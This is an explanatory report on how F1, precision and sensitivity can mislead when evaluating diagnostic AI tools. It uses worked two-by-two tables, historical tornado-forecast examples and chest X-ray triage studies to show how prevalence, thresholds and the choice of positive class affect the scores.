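# Why the F1 score and precision-recall summaries can mislead for diagnostic tools where true negatives matter

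## What do precision, recall, specificity and F1 measure?

The F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a test or computer program picks out the cases it should find. It combines precision and recall, and is a standard measure in machine learning. Researchers now also report it for diagnostic tools, meaning software that uses data such as a chest X-ray, a heart tracing or blood results to indicate whether a patient has a particular condition. Medicine already had its own measures for this, chiefly sensitivity and specificity, which overlap only in part with those used in machine learning. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom a tool correctly clears, whereas F1 leaves those correctly cleared people out of the calculation. All of these measures are calculated from one table of the tool's correct and incorrect results.

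### The two-by-two table

To judge a diagnostic tool, an evaluator runs it on a group of people and compares each result with the truth, which usually comes from a slower or more invasive method such as a biopsy. Every person falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) have the condition and the tool flags them. False negatives (FN) have the condition but the tool misses them. False positives (FP) do not have the condition but the tool flags them, and true negatives (TN) do not have it and the tool clears them.

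The example below comes from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial with numbers that readers can recompute. In it, 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, so the prevalence, the share of patients with the condition, is 10%.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | TP = 80 | FP = 90 | 170 |
| Tool clears | FN = 20 | TN = 810 | 830 |
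| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four basic measures follow, each of which divides a correct count by the total of its column or its row.

| Measure | Share it gives | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | People with the condition whom the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | People without the condition whom the tool clears | TN / (TN + FP) | 810 / 900 = 0.90 |
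| Precision (positive predictive value) | Flagged people who have the condition | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 170 = 0.47 |
| Negative predictive value | Cleared people who do not have the condition | TN / (TN + FN) | 810 / 830 = 0.98 |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the tool is right about ill people and healthy people, respectively. The two predictive values measure how often its positive and negative results are right, and a doctor or patient receiving a result knows only that result, not the true state. In the example, the tool clears nine out of ten healthy people, yet a person it flags is still slightly more likely to be healthy than ill. Healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one, so the tenth of them that the tool wrongly flags amount to 90 false alarms.

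Recall and precision in machine learning have the same formulas as sensitivity and positive predictive value in medicine. The rest of this report uses "sensitivity" and "precision". Names and definitions vary so much across the field that *Metrics for artificial intelligence in medicine*, a reference resource for radiology, gives standard descriptions of 207 measures.

### F1 and the harmonic mean

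F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the example this gives 160 / (160 + 90 + 20) = 160 / 270 = 0.59.

A harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the numbers' reciprocals. It suits precision and sensitivity because the two fractions share a numerator, the number of true positives. The reciprocal of precision is 170 / 80, the number of people the tool flags for each case it finds. The reciprocal of sensitivity is 100 / 80, the number of ill people for each case it finds. Both are amounts per true positive, so they can be averaged like any two quantities in the same unit. Their average is 1.69, so F1 is 1 / 1.69, or 0.59.

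There is also a practical reason to use the harmonic mean, which is that an ordinary average rewards a tool that scores perfectly on one measure and poorly on the other. A tool that flags all 1,000 patients has a sensitivity of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, not far below the 0.64 of the real tool in the example, while the harmonic mean is 0.18.

| Tool | Precision | Sensitivity | Ordinary average | F1 |
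|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Flags everybody | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Flags one ill patient and nobody else | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Both values equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Values far apart | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

F1 is less than twice the smaller of precision and recall, unless both are zero. A tool with a precision of 0.10 therefore cannot reach an F1 of 0.20, however many cases it finds. The last two rows use figures from Chinchor's *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* (1992), an early account of the score. The paper presents the lopsided system's lower score as what a single measure should produce.

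The formula also treats its two ingredients alike. If the values in the last row change places, so that precision is 0.80 and sensitivity 0.20, F1 is still 0.32. For patients the two tools are very different, since one finds four cases in five and raises four false alarms for each, while the other raises few false alarms and misses four cases in five. A more general version, the Fβ score, allows for this with a weight β:

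Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

Setting β to 1 gives F1. Values above 1 give more weight to sensitivity, and values below 1 give more weight to precision. The tool in the running example scores 0.70 on F2 and 0.51 on F0.5 because its sensitivity is higher than its precision.

### From a probability to a yes or no

The table requires a yes or no for every patient, but many AI tools produce a probability, or a score that behaves like one, so somebody has to choose a decision threshold. Patients at or above the threshold count as positive and the rest as negative. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, with more extensive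 surgery for women at or above it and a more conservative operation for women below it. Van Calster and colleagues argue that such thresholds should rest on medical grounds, meaning how bad each kind of mistake is. They report that when they asked clinicians from different countries about ADNEX, the reasonable range was 5% to 40%.

Moving the threshold changes every cell of the table. Baygin and colleagues show this by applying five thresholds to one set of simulated scores for 2,000 patients, a tenth of whom have the condition. They had picked the thresholds by different rules on separate data.

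| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.280 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.353 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 0.415 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.500 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.568 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Going from the highest threshold to the lowest finds 34 more of the 200 ill patients and produces about 280 more false alarms among the 1,800 healthy ones. Sensitivity rises and specificity falls, as they must when the threshold drops and the scores stay the same. The F1 score ranges from 0.52 to 0.74 although the model never changes. An F1 score therefore describes a tool at a particular threshold, and readers need to know that threshold to interpret a published F1.

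A risk threshold of 10% can be taken literally only if the predicted probabilities are accurate. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten has the condition. A tool can rank ill patients mostly above healthy ones and still be badly calibrated.

Baygin and colleagues isolate this in a second simulation, with 5,000 patients whose true risks they knew. They made two distorted copies of the probabilities, one squeezed towards 50% and the other stretched towards 0% and 100%. All three versions rank the patients in the same order and give each patient the same yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy (the share of answers that are correct) is therefore 0.769 for all three, and F1 at that threshold must also be the same. But the calibration slope, which is 1 when the probabilities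 are neither too moderate nor too extreme, was 2.08 for the squeezed copy, 1.04 for the original and 0.52 for the stretched one.

The distortion becomes serious when a doctor acts at some other threshold. Based on how the copies were built, a displayed risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 1% in the squeezed version and 25% in the stretched version. A doctor who operates at a displayed risk of 10% would operate on many patients with almost no risk of disease if using the squeezed version, and would leave alone patients with a one in four chance of disease if using the stretched version.

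### Where the measures came from

F1 began in information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. In that field, the four groups are relevant documents that the system retrieves, relevant documents it misses, irrelevant documents it retrieves, and irrelevant documents it does not retrieve. For a typical query, the last group is almost the entire collection, but the person searching never sees it and gains nothing from knowing its size.

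The F score is 1 − E, where E is an effectiveness measure that van Rijsbergen (1979) derived from assumptions about what a searcher wants, in *Evaluation*, a chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*. Pairs of precision and recall values have no absolute ranking, so van Rijsbergen postulated an ordering and stated its conditions. One is that a searcher who gives up some precision for more recall will be less willing to do so a second time. Another sets the weight β as the ratio of recall to precision at which the searcher would trade a little of one for an equal amount of the other.

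When β is 1, E is the number of documents in the retrieved set or the relevant set but not both, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. In the running example, 20 ill patients were not flagged and 90 flagged patients were not ill. With 170 patients flagged and 100 ill, E is (20 + 90) / (170 + 100), or 0.41, and the F1 score is 1 − E, or 0.59. The calculation does not use the 810 people who were neither flagged nor ill.

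Van Rijsbergen chose to leave true negatives out of the measure. The chapter's table has a cell for them, the irrelevant documents that the system doesn't retrieve. The chapter also defines fallout, the share of irrelevant documents that the system retrieves, which equals 1 minus specificity. Van Rijsbergen built the measure on precision and recall because they were the most common pair and people understood them fairly well, and added that the same analysis would work for fallout and recall.

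The score became established through the Message Understanding Conferences, where competing programs extracted facts from texts such as reports of terrorist incidents. Chinchor explains that the organisers found it hard to rank the systems on precision and recall, because the two mattered equally and improving one tended to lower the other. They therefore adopted van Rijsbergen's F-measure for the 1992 round. The scoring sheet still listed fallout for some items, though the analysts rarely used it. Christen, Hand and Kirielle describe in a later review of the F-measure how interest in it then spread from retrieval to classification in general.

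Medicine came to use sensitivity and specificity instead. *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* (1914) described a test that was positive in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, which in modern terms is a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90. It warned that such figures give doctors a feeling of security. The book chapter *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Value* credits the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy with introducing the two terms in work on chest X-rays, but his 1947 paper, *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, already calls measuring both "the usual procedure".

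Yerushalmy studied screening for tuberculosis, where most of the people examined are healthy and each positive film leads to further examination. The study also showed a weakness in the two-by-two table, which depends on someone deciding who has the disease. Five experts read the same 1,256 films, and one marked 56 of them as positive while another marked 100. Yerushalmy's first remedy was to count a person as positive only when at least three of the five readers agreed, which left 61 cases. Judged against those, three other types of X-ray film each missed 10%. Errors in the reference standard affect any sensitivity, specificity or F1 score calculated from it.

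For decades the two traditions had little to do with each other. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for "F score" or "F1-score" and found fewer than 100 records for 2013 and nearly 3,000 for 2023. They attribute the rise to machine learning. The machine learning terms "precision" and "recall" also became far more common in medical papers over the same period. The search includes papers that have nothing to do with diagnosis, but PubMed's growth could explain only a small part of an increase of about thirtyfold. Some of the new papers rely heavily on the score. Assel and Vickers cite a study by Duan and colleagues that used F1 to select the best of several models for predicting the spread of breast cancer, and then suggested that the model could help to reduce deaths.

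Researchers rarely use the weight, β, that van Rijsbergen put into the formula. A search for "F1 score" returned 13,531 records, compared with 88 for "F2 score", 8 for "F0.5 score" and 2 for "F3 score". Another 2,113 had "F score" with no weight in the name. Assel and Vickers then read the first 20 records in which researchers had applied the score to a prediction model or diagnostic test in people. Nine specified F1, and the other eleven gave no weight, which Assel and Vickers took to mean that β was 1.

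## What does F1 leave out, and when does that matter?

The F-score leaves out true negatives whatever the weight β, and for good reason. When a condition is rare, most people in a test group are healthy, so a measure that counts true negatives can be high even for a tool that never finds a case.

### How true negatives inflate accuracy

The best-known example is a set of tornado forecasts that J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued twice a day in the spring of 1884 for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pooled the results into a two-by-two table.

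| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the share of correct forecasts, which is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the same counts and reports that some districts reached 100% for all three months. Two months after Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been correct 98.2% of the time and required no study of the weather.

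Finley's forecasts had some value, since they warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes. They were still less accurate than a rule that never warns of a tornado, because the 28 hits came with 72 false alarms and accuracy counts a hit and an avoided false alarm equally.

Baygin and colleagues constructed a medical version of this problem, known as the accuracy paradox. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition. They compare a rule that declares everybody healthy with a screening model that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

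| Rule | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Screening model | 80 | 20 | 495 | 9,405 | 0.949 | 0.24 |

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of ill and healthy people. For the screening model it is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.949. Sensitivity has a weight of 1%, so finding all 100 ill people instead of 80 would raise accuracy by only 0.002. F1 ranks the two rules more sensibly, because a tool with no true positives always scores 0.

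Gilbert's first remedy, in 1884, was much like F1. He divided the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast, observed or both, which gives 28 / (28 + 72 + 23), or 0.228. Meteorologists now call this the threat score. F1 differs only in counting the hits twice in both the numerator and the denominator, so for Finley's forecasts it is 56 / (56 + 72 + 23), or 0.37. F1 equals twice the threat score divided by one plus the threat score, so the two scores always rank forecasters in the same order. The idea behind F1 is therefore almost a century older than van Rijsbergen's derivation.

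Gilbert was dissatisfied with this ratio because its size depends on whether the event is common or rare. Others in the debate did not accept that correct negatives were worthless. Finley had argued in the original paper that deciding when conditions were unfavourable to tornadoes also took careful study. In 1887, Hazen distinguished ordinary days from the 50 or so days a year on which tornadoes were very likely. A correct "no tornado" takes little skill on an ordinary day but a good deal on a dangerous one. The same holds in medicine, where it is easier to clear a healthy volunteer of pneumonia than a patient who has a fever and a cough but no pneumonia.

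In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle argued that Finley's mistake was to average the success rates of two very different kinds of prediction. Reporting the two rates separately fixes this without discarding the correct negatives. Finley's forecasts then have a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 97%. The rule that always forecasts "no tornado" has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, which makes it obvious that the rule never predicts a tornado.

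### One F1 score, many specificities

Leaving out true negatives also has a drawback. Baygin and colleagues fix the other three counts at 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, and increase the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000.

| TN | Healthy people tested | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
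| 100 | 110 | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.900 |

In every row the tool finds 90 of 100 ill people and raises 10 false alarms, so F1 is always 0.900. Those 10 false alarms are all the healthy people in the top row, where the tool correctly clears no one, but only one healthy person in a thousand in the bottom row.

The effect does not require a test group as unusual as one with only 10 healthy people. Suppose three clinics each test 1,000 patients, and the tool in each has a precision, sensitivity and F1 score of 0.80.

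| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 800 | 500 | 50 |
| TP | 640 | 400 | 40 |
| FN | 160 | 100 | 10 |
| FP | 160 | 100 | 10 |
| TN | 40 | 400 | 940 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 20% | 80% | 98.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 20% | 80% | 98.9% |

In Clinic A, the tool is useless. It flags 640 of the 800 ill patients, which is 80%, and 160 of the 200 healthy ones, which is also 80%. Flagging 800 patients at random would, on average, produce the same table. A patient whom the tool clears still has an 80% chance of being ill, the same as before the test. In Clinic C, the tool raises a false alarm for about 1% of healthy patients, and a patient whom it clears has about a 1% chance of being ill. The results differ because the condition is much more common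 in some clinics than in others, but nobody could tell from precision, sensitivity and F1 that the tool is useless in Clinic A.

Knowing how many healthy patients were tested would be enough to tell the clinics apart. The number of false positives equals TP × (1 − precision) / precision, which in Clinic A is 640 × 0.25, or 160. Clinic A tested 200 healthy patients, so the tool wrongly flags 80% of them and its specificity is 20%. A reader can therefore calculate specificity from a paper that reports only precision and sensitivity, but needs to know how many of the tested people were healthy.

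False alarms still lower F1, even though it leaves out true negatives. On a fixed test set, every healthy person is either a true negative or a false positive, so each true negative lost adds a false positive, which lowers precision and therefore F1. In the previous section's example of 1,000 patients, 80 true positives, 20 false negatives and 90 false positives among 900 healthy people gave an F1 of 0.59. With 45 false positives it would be 0.71, and with 180 it would be 0.44. If two tools have the same sensitivity on the same test set, the one with the higher specificity always has the higher F1.

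F1 leaves out the number of healthy people tested, so it doesn't measure what share of them get a false positive. Ninety false positives are 10% of 900 healthy people and 1% of 9,000, but F1 is 0.59 in either case. This omission matters most when somebody compares scores from different test sets, or uses a single score to judge how well a tool performs on healthy people.

### Which group counts as positive

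F1 also depends on which group the evaluator calls positive. Baygin and colleagues show this with one table of 1,000 cases. With the condition as the positive class, there are 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 930 true negatives, and F1 is 0.727. If the evaluator calls the healthy group positive instead, the 930 become true positives, the 40 become true negatives, and the false positives and false negatives swap. F1 is then 0.984, although the tool's result for every patient is the same.

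Swapping the positive and negative labels leaves the tool's 30 errors unchanged but raises F1 from 80 / 110 (0.73) to 1,860 / 1,890 (0.98). F1 rises because it counts correct answers only for the class labelled positive, and the swap increases that number from 40 to 930. Measures that treat the two classes alike, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, stay the same.

Gilbert had noticed the same thing in Finley's data, where the ratio was 0.228 for tornadoes and 0.966 for "no tornado". He then devised a second measure, corrected for lucky guesses, that was 0.216 for both.

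Diagnostic studies usually treat patients with the condition as the positive class, so F1 focuses on the harder and more important group. But some papers average the F1 scores for the two groups, and the result depends heavily on the type of average. The table of 1,000 cases gives the following values.

| What the paper calls F1 | Value |
|---|---|
| F1 with the condition as positive | 0.727 |
| Macro average (plain mean of the two scores) | 0.856 |
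| Micro average (counts pooled over both groups) | 0.970 |
| Weighted average (each score weighted by group size) | 0.971 |
| F1 with healthy as positive | 0.984 |

When each patient belongs to exactly one group, the micro average equals accuracy, so it brings back the problem that F1 was meant to solve. The weighted average nearly does the same, because healthy people make up 95% of the cases. Baygin and colleagues found a similar spread in an example with three groups, where the micro average was 0.890 and the macro average 0.707, while the smallest group had an F1 of only 0.444. They conclude that authors should state the positive class with every F1 value, and the averaging rule with every averaged one.

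### What a true negative is worth

For a patient, a true negative means no biopsy, no repeat scan and no weeks of worry about a disease they don't have. With ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model described earlier, a true negative is a woman with a benign tumour who has the more conservative operation. Van Calster and colleagues ask anyone who sets a decision threshold to consider the consequences of all four outcomes, including true negatives. They accept that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some uses outside medicine, but say they generally matter in medicine.

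*A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning* (Miller, Portlock and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of carrier screening, in which laboratories look for people who carry a disease-causing mutation. Part of the purpose is to identify people who do not carry it, but F1 does not directly count correctly identified non-carriers. Miller and colleagues still consider F1 more suitable than accuracy when one group is much larger than the other.

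Some tools exist mainly to produce true negatives. The clearest case is software that picks out normal chest X-rays so that a radiologist can read them later or not at all. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains why British hospitals are interested. The country has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. If software could report the normal X-rays, those patients would get their results sooner, and radiologists would have more time for subtle or urgent cases. British rules currently require a human operator to sign off each report, so the software cannot yet do this alone.

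Such a tool has to miss very little, so its makers set the threshold low, which reduces specificity. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%. They add that false positives can bias the radiologist who reads the film next and lead to unnecessary investigations. They also caution that a correct "normal" does not always remove the need for further tests, since a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear.

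Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested a commercial product of this type in a silent trial at five sites of Britain's National Health Service, running the software in the background without affecting patients' care. Over 12 months it processed 63,083 X-rays from adults and called 12,422 of them, or 20%, normal. With "abnormal" as the positive class, sensitivity was 97%, specificity 35%, precision 57% and negative predictive value 94%. The software and the radiologists agreed that 18.5% of all the X-rays were normal, and these could have gone to the back of the queue.

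The precision and sensitivity imply an F1 score of about 0.72, which reveals little about how well the product serves its purpose. Software that called every X-ray abnormal would spare radiologists no work. Going by the trial's rounded percentages, about 47% of the films were abnormal, so this software would have a precision of 0.47, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.64. The real product correctly cleared more than 11,000 films, but its F1 score is only 0.08 higher. If "normal" were the positive class, the real product would have an F1 score of about 0.51 and the other software would have 0.

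Storey and colleagues also asked experts to review the cases where the software and the radiologists disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses. They report a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 X-rays. But the software sent four-fifths of those X-rays to a radiologist. Among the 12,422 it called normal, the miss rate is 0.25%, or about one in 400, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital that plans to leave such X-rays unread.

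F1 can also rank such tools in an order that has little to do with how useful they are. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays. It tabulated the true and false positives and negatives for each study, so F1 can be calculated. Three of the studies show the pattern.

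| Setting | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,090 | 10 | 309 | 120 | 99.1% | 28.0% | 0.87 |
| South Korean health screening | 632 | 18 | 2,729 | 2,508 | 97.2% | 47.9% | 0.32 |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 18,883 | 749 | 354,308 | 935,503 | 96.2% | 72.5% | 0.10 |

Sensitivity is similar in the three studies, but specificity rises and F1 falls from the top row to the bottom. The Danish tool has by far the highest F1 score and cleared the smallest share of healthy people. The 120 normal films it cleared were only 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study, according to *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023), a news release from the Radiological Society of North America. The tool used for visa applicants cleared more than 900,000 normal films and has an F1 score of 0.10, largely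 because only 1.5% of its X-rays were abnormal. The comparison does not show which product is best, since the studies used different software on different populations. Vasilev and colleagues also had to reconstruct the counts for the Korean and Emirati studies from published percentages.

Breast screening offers a second example of this kind of tool. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers 461,818 examinations in Germany, of which the AI tagged 262,055 (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists could still recall women whose images were tagged as normal, and doctors later diagnosed cancer in 45 of these women. Nearly all the tag's value lies in the other 262,000 or so examinations, which an F1 score with cancer as the positive class would leave out.

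Negative predictive value measures how often a "normal" result is correct, but using it alone in place of F1 brings back Finley's problem. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a sample of 346 emergency chest X-rays in which AI had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Only four of the patients had the condition, and the AI found three of them. A rule that cleared all 346 patients would have missed every case and still had a negative predictive value of 342 / 346, or 98.8%. A buyer of a tool that rules disease out needs to know its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it finds) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and F1 uses only sensitivity.

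### Tasks with no true negatives to count

The case for F1 is much stronger when the task is to find things and the true negatives can't be counted. Web search and document retrieval, where the score began, are close to this. In medicine, the main examples are marking lesions in an image and extracting facts from text.

Suppose that software searches 100 lung scans for nodules, which are small spots that may be cancer. Fifty of the scans contain one nodule each. The software marks 40 of the nodules correctly, misses 10, and puts 10 marks where there is no nodule. Its F1 score is 80 / (80 + 10 + 10), or 0.80. Calculating specificity also requires the number of places without a nodule, which depends on how the evaluator divides up the scans. With 64 squares per scan, 6,350 squares contain no nodule, and specificity is 99.84%. With 10,000 squares per scan, 999,950 contain no nodule, and specificity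 is 99.999%. An evaluator could bring specificity as close to 100% as they liked by drawing smaller squares. F1 avoids this problem because it uses only the numbers of nodules and marks, which don't depend on the squares.

Bai, Cui and Finkelstein (2026), in *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had two language models list the heart and lung symptoms mentioned in 500 clinical notes, and compared the lists with those of human annotators. Precision, sensitivity and F1 are natural choices here too, because a true negative would be a phrase that is not a symptom and that the model did not extract, and nobody can say how many such phrases a note contains.

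| Model | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Both models worked on the same notes and found nearly the same share of the symptoms, so the gap in F1 reflects Llama's larger number of wrong extractions. F1 is easiest to interpret in this situation.

The second part of the same study is a less clear case. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to assign codes to symptoms from a short section of the International Classification of Diseases. Because that list is finite, an evaluator could count the codes that a model correctly left out for each note. But almost all the codes would be irrelevant to any given note, so specificity would be close to 100% for nearly any model, and F1 remains a reasonable choice. Bai and colleagues also told the models to skip symptoms recorded as absent, as in "no cough",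 which makes sense for compiling a list of symptoms. However, a doctor who wants to know which patients do not have a cough needs those statements, and the F1 score for extraction does not cover them.

There is also a mathematical reason why leaving out true negatives loses little when they are very numerous. Doolittle's measure of forecasting success, which uses all four counts, approaches precision multiplied by sensitivity as the total number of occasions grows without limit. For Finley's data, with 2,680 true negatives, the two are close, at 0.142 and 0.154. In Clinic A, which has only 40 true negatives, Doolittle's measure is 0, while precision multiplied by sensitivity is 0.64.

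People sometimes say that true negatives are unavailable when they mean that nobody has checked them. Women with a normal mammogram do not have biopsies, so some of those counted as healthy may have an undetected cancer. Finley had the same problem, and admitted that more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts. This problem is not a reason to prefer F1, because undetected cancers are false negatives, and F1 needs the number of false negatives just as specificity needs the number of true negatives. Of the measures discussed so far, only precision avoids this problem, since it needs follow-up only for the people whom the tool flagged.

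Labelling a patient as having or not having a condition is a different task from finding lesions or phrases. Once the reference standard has been applied to everyone tested, the number of healthy people is known, and the tool can classify each of them correctly or incorrectly. The same software can be used for both tasks. In the lung scan example, 50 of the 100 patients have no nodule. If the hospital recalls anyone with a mark, and the 10 false marks fall on 10 different healthy patients, it wrongly recalls 20% of healthy people. If all 10 marks fall on one healthy patient's scan, it wrongly recalls 2%. The F1 score for finding nodules is 0.80 in both cases.

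## Why does the same tool get a different F1 in another population?

F1 depends on prevalence, so the same diagnostic tool can have different F1 scores in different populations. A chest X-ray tool may be used in an intensive care unit, where most patients are ill, and at a visa office, where almost nobody is. Even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, its F1 score will be much lower at the visa office.

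### F1 in terms of prevalence

Sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and prevalence (p) together determine every cell of the two-by-two table, apart from its overall size. Of N people tested, pN have the condition and (1 − p)N do not. The counts that F1 uses are therefore:

TP = N × p × Se

FN = N × p × (1 − Se)

FP = N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Putting them into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) makes N cancel:

F1 = 2pSe / (pSe + p + (1 − p)(1 − Sp))

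Dividing the top and bottom by p gives a version that is easier to interpret:

F1 = 2Se / (Se + 1 + r(1 − Sp)), where r = (1 − p) / p

r is the number of healthy people tested for each ill person. It multiplies only the false positive rate, so prevalence affects F1 only through the number of false alarms per ill person. A tool with 100% specificity would have the same F1 at any prevalence.

Baygin and colleagues calculated how a tool with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would perform in groups of 10,000 people. The last column of the table gives the F1 score of a rule that flags everyone.

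| Prevalence | TP | FP | Precision | F1 | F1 if everybody is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.667 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.182 |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 0.296 | 0.432 | 0.095 |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

In every row, the tool detects 80% of ill people and gives 90% of healthy people a negative result. F1 still falls from 0.842 to 0.016 because the number of healthy people per ill person rises from 1 to 999.

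As prevalence falls, F1 drops slowly at first and then steeply. If everybody tested were ill, F1 would be 2Se / (1 + Se), or 0.89, which is not much above the score at 50% prevalence. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives a turning point from sensitivity and specificity. A tool's F1 scores at any two prevalences above that point differ by at most a factor of 1.5, but there is no such limit below it. For this tool the turning point is a prevalence of 26%, where F1 is 0.77. Many screening programmes operate at prevalences far below that.

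### The score for flagging everybody

A rule that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the prevalence. That is 0.33 at a prevalence of 20% and 0.79 at 65.9%. An F1 of 0.79 could therefore be much better than flagging everybody or no better, depending on the prevalence in the population tested.

Lavazza and Morasca (2023), in *Common Problems With the Usage of F-Measure and Accuracy Metrics*, use a different baseline, a program that flags people at random with a probability equal to the prevalence. On average, its precision, sensitivity and F1 all equal the prevalence. They point out that a seemingly high F1 of 0.85 is worse than random guessing when 90% of the people tested have the condition. They call the same score mediocre when the prevalence is 80%.

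If a program flags a random share q of people in a population with prevalence p, its precision is p and its sensitivity is q, so its F1 is 2pq / (p + q). This rises with q and is highest when the program flags everyone. At a prevalence of 80%, flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.89, which is higher than that of a tool with an F1 of 0.85.

Some of the earlier F1 scores look better or worse when compared with their baselines. The useless tool in Clinic A had an F1 of 0.80, but flagging everybody there would have scored 0.89. The X-ray software tested in Danish hospitals had an F1 of 0.87 against a baseline of 0.84. The software used on visa applicants had an F1 of 0.10, but its baseline was 0.03.

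A tool can be good even if its F1 is below the baseline, though a tool above the baseline must be doing better than chance. Suppose that 65.9% of patients have a condition, and a tool finds 60% of them with no false positives. Its F1 is 0.75, which is below the baseline of 0.79 for flagging everybody. Rearranging the formula shows that a tool beats the baseline only if the share of ill people it misses is smaller than its true negatives as a share of everyone tested. When few of the people tested are healthy, there can't be many true negatives, so a modest number of missed cases is enough to put the tool below the baseline.

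### Test sets with extra cases

Developers often add cases of a rare condition to their test sets, because a realistic sample would contain too few to measure sensitivity well. This raises F1 even though the tool hasn't changed.

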